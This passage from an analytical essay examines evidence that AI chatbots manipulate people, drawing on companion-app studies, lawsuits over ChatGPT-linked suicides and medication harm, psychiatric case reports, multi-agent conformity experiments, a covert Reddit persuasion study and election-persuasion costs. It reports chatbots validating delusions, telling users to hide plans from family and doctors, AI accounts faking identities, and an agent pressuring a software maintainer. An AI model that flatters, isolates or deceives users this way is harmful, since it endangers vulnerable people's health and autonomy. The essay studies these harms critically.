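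This is the clearest evidence from real products that a system needs little information to manipulate people. Everyone in a group received the same sentence, regardless of what they had said in the previous 15 minutes. The sentence contained no facts about any subject and required no prediction about anyone else. It worked because most people are curious and reluctant to be rude, so it required only a very general model of people.

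However, the harm was at most a minute or two of someone's time. Participants also said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so they may have had less reason to leave than someone who needed to be elsewhere. In a later experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, the tactics made people feel manipulated and more inclined to abandon the app, especially when the companion sounded needy or coercive.

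### Weeks of daily use

Only studies that follow people over time can show whether repeated use changes them. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a four-week trial in which participants used a chatbot daily. By the end, they were slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less with other people. They were also more emotionally dependent on chatbots, and their chatbot use had become more problematic.

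The researchers compared different ways of talking to the chatbot and different kinds of conversation, but had no comparison group that didn't use a chatbot. They acknowledge that holidays or the change of season could explain the shifts in loneliness and socialising. Seasonal change seems less likely to make people more dependent on a chatbot, but asking them to use one every day may be enough to create a habit, regardless of what the chatbot says.

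Participants who talked to the chatbot for longer were lonelier, saw less of other people and were more dependent on it, according to the summary of the trial in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025). These effects were small, and they don't show whether the longer use or the problems came first. Long conversations might have left less time for friends, or people having a lonely month might have talked more.

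Dependence on a chatbot makes harmful manipulation easier, though it is not itself manipulation, since someone can rely on a chatbot that gives excellent advice. A chatbot could make a user dependent just by being pleasant company every evening, long before it gave any bad advice.

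## Case reports and lawsuits

Lawsuits, newspaper investigations and psychiatric case reports show what eventually happened to the person, which most chat logs don't. But a case usually becomes public only when somebody blames the chatbot.

The number of lawsuits is growing quickly. In February, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) brought twelve suits over ChatGPT together under one judge. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on a single day in October, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. Florida had sued in June. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. They also cite its models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulates users to keep them engaged.

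These six cases differ in kind, and most have left more public evidence than usual.

| Person | Outcome | Public evidence of the chats | State of the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sewell Setzer, 14 | Died by suicide, February 2024 | Excerpts | Settled before a ruling on the merits |
| Adam Raine, 16 | Died by suicide, April 2025 | Excerpts; full transcripts under seal | Among the twelve coordinated suits |
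| Eugene Torres, 42 | Delusion and dangerous advice | Transcript given to the New York Times | Not among the twelve coordinated suits |
| Allan Brooks, 47 | Three weeks of delusion | Transcript given to the New York Times | Among the twelve coordinated suits |
| Michael Lines, 34 | Survived a suicide attempt | Excerpts in his complaint | Filed July 2026 |
| Bowen Wan, 31 | Died of a complication of epilepsy, February 2026 | Over 270,000 messages, reviewed by the New York Times | Filed October 2026 |

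### Two teenagers

Sewell Setzer, a schoolboy in Florida, spent months talking to a Character.AI chatbot that played Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. Kevin Roose reported in the New York Times in October 2024 that Setzer told the chatbot he had thought about suicide. It replied in character that it would not let him hurt himself or leave. In their last exchange, he said he could come home right away, and the chatbot urged him to. By then he had lost interest in his friends and hobbies. He had seen a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, but stopped going after five sessions.

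His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google. Character.AI expressed its condolences and later barred minors from open-ended chats. A federal judge let most of the claims proceed in May 2025, but lawyers disagree about whether she decided that the chatbot is a product. According to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), she treated it as one because the claims concerned its design. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, describes the question as still open. The parties then settled, so no court has decided whether the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death.

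The chatbot may have done harm here because it failed to recognize the user's state of mind. A person who remembered his earlier messages might have understood "coming home" as a threat of suicide, but the chatbot only had to continue a love story by producing what a queen would say to an absent lover.

Adam Raine, a Californian, first used ChatGPT for schoolwork. Over several months he told it about his suicidal thoughts and attempts. His parents allege that ChatGPT helped him write a suicide note and advised him to hide an earlier attempt from them, Fortune (2025) reported. When he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where somebody would find it and stop him, ChatGPT asked him not to and suggested making their chat "the first place where someone actually sees you", according to Business Today's *Parents sue OpenAI after 16-year-old's suicide, say ChatGPT became his 'suicide coach'* (2025).

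OpenAI confirmed that the logs were genuine but said they lacked context. In a court filing reported by Insurance Journal (2025), the company denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. Its lawyers said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about having suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* notes that they also blamed his "misuse" of the product. According to his parents' complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did.

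Neither count is strong evidence. A message that recommends a suicide hotline also mentions suicide, so the same message may appear in both totals. And one reply that persuades a boy to hide his distress from his family can harm him even if a hundred others refer him to a hotline. OpenAI has said that its safeguards can weaken over long conversations. In an example that Information Age quotes, ChatGPT recommends a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages gives an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

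### Two men who thought they had discovered something

In June 2025, Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times on Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant who had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal questions before he asked it about the theory that the world is a simulation. He was unhappy after a break-up, and ChatGPT told him that he was one of the few people who could wake up from a false world. When he mentioned that he took sleeping pills and anxiety medication, it told him to stop taking them, take more ketamine and have as little contact with people as possible. When he asked whether he would survive something that would certainly have killed him if he believed in it completely, ChatGPT said he would.

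When Torres eventually accused ChatGPT of lying, it confessed to having manipulated him and claimed to have done the same to twelve other people. The confession is poor evidence of intent, because a chatbot that agrees with its user will also agree when he accuses it. Torres then replaced his earlier unfounded belief with another, that he was talking to a sentient machine. OpenAI told the newspaper that it was working to reduce the ways ChatGPT might unintentionally reinforce harmful behaviour.

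In August 2025, Hill and Dylan Freedman reported in the New York Times on Allan Brooks, a recruiter near Toronto who had asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. Over 21 days and about 300 hours of conversation, he became convinced that he and ChatGPT had invented a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT kept reassuring him. It also urged him to warn the authorities. He wrote to security agencies and experts, and almost nobody answered.

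Brooks eventually described the theory to Google's Gemini, which responded that it was almost certainly false. This resembles the outside evidence in the formal models, where one trusted source can outweigh weeks of agreement. Gemini had an advantage over ChatGPT because it was given a fresh summary and had no long history of endorsing the idea. Brooks sued OpenAI for personal injury in November 2025. The newspaper's transcript is good evidence of what ChatGPT wrote, but it cannot show whether he would have become absorbed in something else that month without ChatGPT.

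### Two people who had disclosed an illness

Michael Lines, a competitive powerlifter with bipolar disorder, says he repeatedly told ChatGPT that he took medication for the disorder. According to Reuters' *ChatGPT sued for 'fueling delusions'* (2026), he alleges that the chatbot agreed with his belief that he was Jesus Christ and later posed as a divine being. After several weeks, he told the chatbot he wanted to end his life, and it replied that this was his moment "to step out, to detach". He attempted suicide, and police found him in time.

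Lines was already manic when the conversations began, so he claims that ChatGPT worsened the episode, not that it caused it. He also argues that OpenAI knew its chatbot could be especially harmful to people with mental illness but didn't adapt it or warn them. OpenAI did not immediately comment on the suit, and the public evidence is still mostly his own account.

Bowen Wan's case is better documented. She was a software engineer who had had epilepsy since she was 14. In November 2025 Amazon told her she would lose her job, and she worried that her epilepsy drug was affecting her speech and would hurt her chances of finding another job. She told ChatGPT about this. Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o’s alleged role in woman’s death* (2026) reports that the New York Times reviewed her messages and found that the chatbot drew up schedules for reducing the drug to nothing within weeks and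 attributed her doctors' advice to "risk aversion". She expressed concern about the plan at least 158 times, and it kept reassuring her. When she described confusion and lost time, as in her earlier seizures, it told her not to worry.

Her parents also allege that ChatGPT advised her before an appointment not to mention the reduction, and praised her for refusing a blood test that could have revealed it. She died about two days after her last dose. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that the medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. According to the complaint, the level of the drug in her body was a fifth of the therapeutic minimum. Her neurologist told the New York Times that, given her history, he would not have considered taking her off the drug.

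OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that she had used an older model, which it has since withdrawn. It also said that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care. The company had not yet answered in court when the suit became public. People with epilepsy can die suddenly even when they take their medication, so nobody can be certain that she would have lived on her full dose. But the evidence connects the reassurance to the reduced dose, and the reduced dose to the low drug level, which is unusual among these cases.

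Another suit is even closer to the case of Martin and his chest pain. Scott Winters, a pastor in Florida, alleges that ChatGPT gave him false advice about recurring dizziness and other symptoms and discouraged him from seeing a doctor. He then had a life-threatening pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung, according to Business Standard.

### What psychiatrists have published

*"You're Not Crazy"* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. Her doctors read the logs and found that the chatbot had encouraged this belief. She had also slept very little and taken a prescribed stimulant, either of which can contribute to psychosis. She recovered in hospital on antipsychotic medication. The psychosis returned three months later, after she had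 stopped that medication, resumed the stimulant and continued to use chatbots heavily.

Too many things changed at once for the relapse to isolate the chatbot's effect. The report is still valuable because the doctors were not seeking compensation and could examine both the patient and her messages. One of the October lawsuits has a similar theme. According to Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents Mariah Hill, ChatGPT exploited her longing to communicate with someone who had died.

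Other case reports describe a different type of harm. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a man who became psychotic after he consulted ChatGPT and replaced his table salt with a toxic bromide salt. He wanted to remove chloride from his diet and apparently got bad chemistry advice. His doctors never saw the conversation, but nothing in the report suggests that the chatbot had to flatter or pressure him.

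Clinical records cover more people in less depth. For *Potentially Harmful Consequences of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbot Use Among Patients With Mental Illness*, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026) searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark for mentions of chatbots. They found 38 patients (0.07%) whose chatbot use might have had harmful consequences, most often by strengthening delusions. This percentage is not a rate of harm, because clinicians did not routinely ask about chatbots and would have missed cases. Also, a note that a patient discussed his delusions with ChatGPT does not show that ChatGPT made them worse. Some of the other patients seemed to benefit from chatbots.

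The Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe that chatbots have harmed them or their relatives, collects cases. Chandra and colleagues cite its count of nearly 300 cases of delusional spirals, with links to at least 14 deaths. The cases come from people who found the group and volunteered their own stories or somebody else's. The count therefore shows that many people attribute serious harm to chatbots, but it doesn't measure how many users suffer such harm. If press coverage brings people to the group, changes in the count won't track changes in the true number.

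### What the cases have in common

In most of these cases, the user talked to the chatbot for weeks or months and told it something personal, and the chatbot agreed when a friend would have objected. Wan was sending more than 1,500 messages a week by 2025, and her parents say she talked to them less and less. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported that the Raines allege ChatGPT isolated Adam from his family.

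Withdrawal is hard to interpret, because people often withdraw when they become depressed or psychotic, with or without a chatbot. Messages that recommended withdrawal are stronger evidence. ChatGPT told Torres to avoid people, discouraged Adam from letting his family discover his plans and allegedly told Wan to keep her plans from her doctors. Brooks's case fits this pattern less well, because ChatGPT encouraged him to contact strangers. Most of them never replied, so they didn't help him.

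The users supplied most of the personal information the chatbots needed. Wan said she was afraid of losing her fluency, and Lines named his diagnosis. EURweb's *OpenAI Sued After Seattle Woman With Epilepsy Dies Following ChatGPT Medication Advice* quotes one of the Wan family's lawyers, who says the model used what Wan had told it to present itself as a warm and knowledgeable guide. In eWeek's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen’s Fatal Overdose*, the parents of Sam Nelson, a teenager who died after taking several drugs, allege that GPT-4o retained his history of drug use and tailored its later answers to it.

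This information was far more relevant than the age, political party or hobbies that researchers gave their chatbots in the personalisation experiments, because it concerned the decision the person was making. But, as with Martin, using it took little insight. Someone who says she hopes to stop taking a drug has already indicated which answer she would like.

Subject knowledge mattered more in some cases than in others. Writing a schedule for reducing an epilepsy drug requires some knowledge of pharmacology, and Brooks probably would not have stayed interested for 300 hours without convincing mathematical language. The chatbot character Setzer talked to needed almost no subject knowledge.

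None of these outcomes seems to have depended on an accurate model of society. ChatGPT made claims about how other people and institutions would behave, but some were badly wrong, such as the claim that experts would rush to hear from Brooks. The same seems true in the case of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, his estate alleges that ChatGPT convinced him that his mother, who took no part in the conversation, was trying to kill him.

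The advice to Wan about her appointment comes closest to an exception. Telling a patient to hide something from her doctor makes sense only if the doctor would object, so the chatbot may have predicted how a third person would react. Or it may have just endorsed her own reluctance to mention it. Any prediction concerned only one doctor, and the advice required no knowledge of how a health system works.

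### Prior illness

Defendants will argue that the user's illness came first. They can claim that it was developing anyway and that excessive chatbot use was a symptom. Joe Simpson, a forensic psychiatrist whom Allen Frances interviewed for Psychiatric Times' *The Psychiatrist's Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (2026), compares the problem to the long debate over cannabis and psychosis. He expects experts to dispute the question case by case, since there is little research on how chatbots affect mental health over time.

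The objection is strong for Raine, Setzer and Lines, who all had earlier symptoms. It is weaker for Brooks and Torres, who reportedly had no history of psychosis and were past the age when it most often begins, although Torres took ketamine, which can cause similar symptoms. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026 after three months of conversations with ChatGPT about philosophy. In LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), his family says that he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found none. However, teenagers can hide depression well, and someone having a first episode has, by definition, no history of earlier ones.

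A clear prior illness would make it harder to know what would have happened without the chatbot. It would not refute the claim about manipulation or show that the chatbot's replies were harmless, because chatbots may raise risk most in people who are already ill.

### Selection and partial transcripts

About 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year worldwide. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users died by suicide at that rate, there would be about 72,000 deaths a year even if the chatbot had no effect. Some of those people would have confided in it, and a long enough chat log will usually contain some replies that look terrible afterwards. Lawyers and journalists could therefore find dozens of harrowing cases whether ChatGPT made suicide more common, less common or neither, and any deaths it prevented would not appear in lawsuits.

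Lawyers also choose how to describe the cases they find. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), on a blog written mostly by law professors, calls the motion to coordinate the suits "a partisan presentation". The motion attributes "AI-related delusional disorder" to all eight people it covers, including Adam Raine, although public accounts of his case describe suicidal thoughts but no delusions. It also gives one man's age as both 32 and 26. Such summaries may not be reliable as clinical findings.

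The transcripts are better evidence, but the public has seen only parts of most of them. According to PolitiFact, OpenAI objected that the Raines had quoted "selective portions", and it gave the court the full transcripts under seal. OpenAI can be selective too, since a count of helpline referrals omits what the chatbot wrote next. A complete log would resolve most disputes about what ChatGPT wrote. It would provide less evidence about why the user believed the chatbot, and none about how the same person would have fared without it.

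### Why a real effect may be impossible to prove in court

A chatbot could cause many deaths without anyone being able to prove that it caused a particular one. Suppose 20 of 10,000 vulnerable users would die in a year without a chatbot, and 30 die with it. The chatbot has caused 10 extra deaths, but if nothing distinguishes those 10 from the other 20, the chance that it caused any given death is one in three.

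Civil courts usually decide whether a claim is more likely than not to be true. On statistics alone, all thirty families in this example would lose, because the chatbot would have to more than double the risk before it was more likely than not to have caused the harm in any one case. Details of an individual case can change the odds, which is why Wan's falling drug level matters so much. The law also doesn't require the chatbot to be the only cause. Families can lose even if chatbots raise the risk, and companies settle to avoid costs and publicity as well as verdicts, so neither a defeat in court nor a settlement shows whether chatbots are dangerous.

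Some suits may end without a ruling on causation. OpenAI has described ChatGPT as a service, and *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have typically viewed software that way, whereas strict liability for defects applies to products. A ruling on this distinction would decide who pays, but not whether a conversation led someone to harm.

### Validation without a motive

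Simpson points out that a legal claim of undue influence would be difficult, because the influencer has to gain something from the victim's decision, and it is hard to see what a chatbot gains. Plaintiffs answer that the company gains from engagement. That argument concerns why OpenAI designed the product as it did, and doesn't show that any particular reply had a purpose.

El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of manipulation doesn't require a motive, and Wan's case fits it well if the reports are accurate. The chatbot weakened her ability to decide by misrepresenting her symptoms as harmless and discouraging her from having the test that might have corrected her. The parts of Adam Raine's case in which ChatGPT steered him away from people who could have stopped him also fit, but a reply that merely sympathised with his despair would be harder to classify. If manipulation requires intent,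 perhaps none of the six cases qualifies.

Some lawsuits are not about manipulation, however it is defined. James Gates alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Prosecutors dropped the criminal case against her for lack of evidence. If the allegation is true, ChatGPT helped someone who already had a plan or was looking for one, and manipulating her was unnecessary.

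## Small groups, and where a model of society begins to matter

In most of the cases that reached the courts, the user talked to the chatbot alone, and some of the worst advice was not to involve other people. Families, committees and online forums are harder to influence in that their members can compare what they have been told, but they can also be easier to influence because people tend to follow a group.

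Suppose three siblings have inherited a house. A buyer offers half its value and arranges for the chatbot each sibling uses to recommend the sale. The chatbot has a 60% chance of convincing each one. If all three have to sign, the chance of a sale is only 22% (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). If a majority is enough, the chance is 65%, and if the eldest decides alone, it is 60%. The buyer would therefore gain from knowing how the family makes decisions, and perhaps more from knowing that the youngest always copies the eldest. This knowledge goes beyond a model of one person, but it is still about three people, who would probably mention most of it in conversation, and it involves no institution, market or public opinion.

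The calculation assumes that the siblings decide independently, which they won't if they discuss the sale with each other. One who has looked up local prices can warn the other two, and they may discover that the chatbot told each of them a different story. But if two of them already favour the sale, their agreement may sway the third without any new argument.

In the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked participants to judge the lengths of lines after hearing several other people, all secretly working for him, give the same wrong answer. Participants gave that wrong answer too about a third of the time, but much less often if even one other person disagreed with the group.

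### Several agents against one person

*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes conflicting results from earlier research on whether people conform to robots. One team repeated Asch's experiment with robots and found no significant conformity, while another found it with a different set-up. In a further study, children conformed to robots and adults tended to resist.

Chatbots can at least make people feel outnumbered. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024), 94 people discussed two social issues, including whether to allow self-driving cars on public roads, with one, three or five AI agents. The arguments were the same however many agents made them. When the agents disagreed with participants, those who faced three agents moved half a point towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while those who faced one moved slightly away from it. Five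 agents produced no further shift, and more participants rejected their arguments.

One participant who faced one agent reported feeling pressure to agree, compared with four who faced three agents and six who faced five. One of them likened the agents to a "high school clique". Participants did not find the arguments more accurate when more agents made them, so they seem to have responded to the discomfort of being the odd one out. But each group had only about 30 people, and the number of agents significantly affected opinions on just one of the two topics.

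In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) put each of 127 people in a group chat with three GPT-4o agents and varied how the agents agreed with each other. In one condition, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In another, two supported the participant and one dissented. A third began the same way, but the two supporters switched sides one after the other. On factual questions, participants' opinions changed fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed them, and least when only one did. The gradual switch made participants more confident by the end, perhaps because it felt like accumulating evidence.

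The size of those changes should be interpreted cautiously, because the measure counted movement in either direction. When direction was taken into account, the difference between unanimous opposition and the gradual switch narrowly missed statistical significance. The conditions differed little on questions of value. This is in some tension with the results of Song and colleagues, whose participants shifted their opinions on a social issue and didn't treat agreement as evidence.

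When the agents in Lee and Lee's study sounded repetitive or scripted, participants often concluded that the agents were coordinating and held to their original view more firmly. A manipulator who adds more voices therefore risks exposing the coordination. But the manipulator needs to know very little about the target, only that most people dislike being the only one who disagrees.

### AI members of human groups

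Participants in those experiments knew that they were talking to machines, but people online often wouldn't. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) placed undisclosed AI agents in three-member teams that wrote stories, discussed ethical dilemmas or ranked items for survival. Afterwards, 786 people judged whether each teammate was human. They judged 32% of the AI teammates and 28% of the human ones to be AI, which is no better than guessing. Participants who knew more about AI did no better. Participants trusted supportive AI agents more than contrarian ones, but the agents' manner didn't help them recognise the agents as AI.

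AI members can also change what a group settles on without trying to persuade anyone. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people and AI agents spent 40 rounds describing the same abstract shape to randomly chosen partners. After each round, both players saw each other's description and a score for how similar the two descriptions were.

When agents made up an eighth of the players, they adapted to the humans, and the group agreed slightly more than humans did on their own. When they made up a third, agreement fell by 23%. At three quarters, agreement was strong again, but the group used the agents' kind of language. Groups with few agents used words like "rabbit" and "sit", whereas those with many agents used words like "triangle" and "asymmetrical".

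The agents had this influence because their shared training made them start out alike, and because they changed their descriptions less than people did. They didn't need to work out who the leaders were or how a convention spreads. However, people have little reason to care what a shape is called, and a group whose money or safety was at stake might not give way so easily.

An AI participant may also protect a group from bad decisions. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) describes two experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 people, in which small groups discussed the use of AI in healthcare for ten minutes. A bot introduced arguments nobody had raised yet, which broadened the discussion even when the group knew the bot was an AI. A bot like this could have told the three siblings what similar houses sell for.

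### The Reddit experiment

The best-known test of covert AI persuasion in a real community took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster awards it a "delta". Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies there for about four months. The forum's moderators told users about the experiment in April 2025.

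According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the AI accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas. The researchers reported a success rate of 18% for replies tailored to traits such as the poster's age, gender and politics, which an AI inferred from their Reddit history. The rate was 17% for generic replies and about 3% for human users. Since 137 is only 8% of 1,783, the AI accounts' rates can't be shares of all their comments. The gap between tailored and generic replies is as small as in the experiments on personalisation.

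The AI accounts also lied about who they were. One claimed to be a male survivor of sexual assault, another to have been a surrogate mother, and others posed as doctors, lawyers and veterans. A false claim of experience gives the reader a bad reason to believe an argument, so this was manipulation under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, even if the argument was sound. But a delta records that someone who had asked to hear the other side changed their opinion, often on an abstract question. The researchers never published the study, so outsiders can't properly check how they compared AI with humans or how much the false identities contributed.

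Critics objected mainly to the lack of consent. The researchers had even told the AI, falsely, that the users had consented. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", as quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried about the forum, which can hardly work if its members suspect they are arguing with bots. The moderators pointed out that the researchers had broken the forum's rules and contacted the moderators only afterwards.

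The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the question was important enough to justify it, that disclosure would have made the study impossible, and that they had checked every comment for harmful content. The university's ethics commission formally warned the lead researcher but judged the risks minimal and the findings too valuable to suppress. That defence assumes that only the people who replied to the bots were at risk. Retraction Watch quotes Gilbert describing the forum as a public place where people can have their assumptions challenged. Damage to the forum would affect every member.

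The aftermath shows how institutions react once they learn of an influence campaign. The accounts are now suspended. Reddit's chief lawyer said the company was considering legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The company also improved its tools for detecting such accounts, and the ethics committee planned stricter reviews, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that she was concerned about the profiling of users.

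Nobody had to predict this reaction to win deltas, and for four months a manipulator who failed to foresee it would have been no worse off. It would have mattered to someone who needed the campaign to continue for years. But the reaction came only after the researchers told the moderators what they had done, which a fraudster or a foreign government would not do.

### One well-placed person

Some people can cause wide damage by making one bad decision. A software maintainer, for example, decides which changes go into a program that may run on millions of computers. Anyone who talks the maintainer into accepting a malicious change has reached all those computers by influencing one person.

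Human attackers have done almost exactly this. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent over two years winning the trust of the volunteer who maintained XZ Utils, a compression tool used on most Linux systems, while other accounts complained that the volunteer was too slow. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and added a back door, which an engineer found in 2024 before it spread widely. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had used false identities to pressure a software maintainer, who refused.

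Pressuring the maintainer in such a case requires a model of that person, who may be tired, conscientious or grateful for help. Choosing which maintainer to pressure requires other knowledge, such as which programs a great many computers depend on and which have only one overworked volunteer. This knowledge is closer to a map of a network than to psychology, though much of it is public.

A chatbot with enough users doesn't have to pick out the people who could cause serious damage at work. If one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users could do so, it already talks to 8,000 such people a week. A power grid engineer who asks whether she can ignore an alarm might get the same agreeable answer as Martin got about his chest pain. The chatbot could then contribute to serious damage without a plan or any knowledge of the grid or the people who rely on it.

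Organisations protect themselves by requiring a second person to approve dangerous decisions. If a manipulator has a 10% chance of convincing each of two people independently, the chance of convincing both is 1%. The protection is much weaker if the second person usually signs whatever the first has signed, or if both ask the same chatbot.

### What it costs to change a voter's mind

To sway an election, a campaign has to persuade many people. The number of opinions it changes is roughly the number of people it reaches, times the share it persuades, times the share of those who stay persuaded. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates all three for chatbots and for conventional advertising.

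In their first experiment, 5,198 Americans talked to a chatbot running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or watched one of two videos. The chatbot argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. In one video, a teacher supported the same policy, and the other video covered an unrelated topic. The chatbot and the teacher each raised support by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained five weeks later. The chatbot's effect was the same whether or not it claimed to be human. In a second experiment, on three policies, a newer Claude model was no more persuasive than campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

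The researchers then bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations, or $3.63 each, and running the model added about five cents per conversation. If 5 conversations in 100 produce a lasting change, each change costs about $74. They made the same calculation for two other ways of recruiting people and for video advertisements on YouTube.

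| How the campaign gets attention | Cost per view or conversation | Lasting changes assumed | Cost per lasting change |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 1 in 2,000 | $100 |
| Meta advertisement inviting people to chat | $3.68 | 1 in 20 | $74 |
| Meta advertisement offering $1 to chat | $2.64 | 1 in 20 | $53 |
| Paid panel of online survey-takers | $2.39 | 1 in 20 | $48 |

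The chatbot looks cheaper in a comparison whose assumptions heavily favour it. The researchers assumed that the chatbot would be as effective outside the experiment as in it, but that the video would keep only 1% of its effect. That was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked; the median was 14%. At 14%, a lasting change costs about $7 by video, far less than by chatbot. The price they used for video, $50 per thousand views, is also a high estimate, based on the 2024 election. At the prices in Google's own data, $2.70 to $8.10, a lasting change by video costs between $5 and $16 even if only 1% of the effect remains.

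Chen, Kalla and colleagues acknowledge this imbalance. They also found that people who came through Meta's advertisements chatted differently from paid survey-takers, who may be easier to persuade. If the chatbot's effect were half as large outside the experiment, the cost per lasting change would double to between about $96 and $147. The researchers call each lasting change a vote, but participants only gave opinions on a policy.

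### Attention and timing

Scale is a bigger problem for the chatbot than price. The panel of survey-takers has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so persuading 1 in 20 of them would yield 5,500 votes. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the advertisement that offered a dollar, and 73 of them wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. If 130 million American adults saw it and responded at the same rate, it would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 lasting changes, and would cost a little over $4 million.

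The same conversations would persuade about 150,000 people on the day they took place, because the immediate effect was 13 points rather than 5. Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar decay in their *Science* experiments, where 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. A campaign could therefore expect more than twice as much effect from a conversation on the eve of an election as from one five weeks earlier.

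Location matters at least as much. Joe Biden's victory in 2020 depended on Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin, which he won by about 43,000 votes in total, fewer than the 57,000 minds changed in the estimate. But those states cast only about 7% of the national vote, so a campaign spread evenly across the country would have changed around 4,000 minds there. The same number of conversations could be decisive or nearly useless, depending on whether the campaign used polls to choose where to hold them.

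This is society-level knowledge, but it is easy to get, since newspapers publish the election date and list the close states. A human strategist could also choose the voters and leave only the conversations to the chatbot, much as scam operations already divide their work.

Sceptics can also point to Kalla's earlier research with David Broockman. The two examined 49 field experiments and found that campaigns' contact with voters had minimal persuasive effects in general elections. Chen, Kalla and colleagues conclude that chatbots don't pose a substantially greater threat to democracy than existing methods, mainly because few people choose to talk to a political chatbot. They expect the risk to grow as models improve and more people use them.

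That conclusion dates from May 2025, and later experiments in which AI beat professional canvassers weaken its claim about persuasiveness. Its claim about attention is stronger, but it applies to outsiders, who have to advertise to reach people. Almost all of the $3.68 per conversation paid for the advertisement. A company whose chatbot people already use would pay only the five cents it costs to run the model, or $1 per lasting change of opinion. Ten million such conversations would cost $500,000 and, on the same generous assumptions, change 500,000 opinions.

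### Rivals and institutions

The arithmetic assumes there is only one persuader. If both parties ran equally good chatbots and reached the same number of voters, their effects would largely cancel out. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, each candidate had a chatbot that could move voters. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that many open models are small enough to run on a laptop, so special training could put a persuasive system within reach of many groups. That increases the number of possible manipulators but makes it less likely that any one of them is unopposed.

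Competition protects some people more than others. Two campaigns may compete for a voter in Wisconsin, but nobody runs a rival campaign to persuade Martin to see a doctor.

Institutions respond as well. A company that used a popular chatbot to favour one candidate would have to hide the bias from employees, journalists and the opposing party, any of whom could ask the chatbot the same question a thousand times and publish the answers. The company would have to judge how strong the bias could be before others noticed, and how regulators would react. An unintended bias is easier to overlook, because there is no plan for anyone to leak.

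### How small influences add up

Such a bias could still matter if people passed it on. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine LLMs to write or improve social media posts on contested topics while preserving their meaning. The models generally shifted the opinions in the posts anyway. One of Google's Gemma models made posts more favourable to every topic tested except atheism. The researchers measured these shifts with software that scores the opinion in a text, not by asking readers.

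They then added the AI to a standard model of how opinions spread through a network. In this model, each person's new opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion and the opinions they read in other people's posts. The AI alters every post before anyone else reads it.

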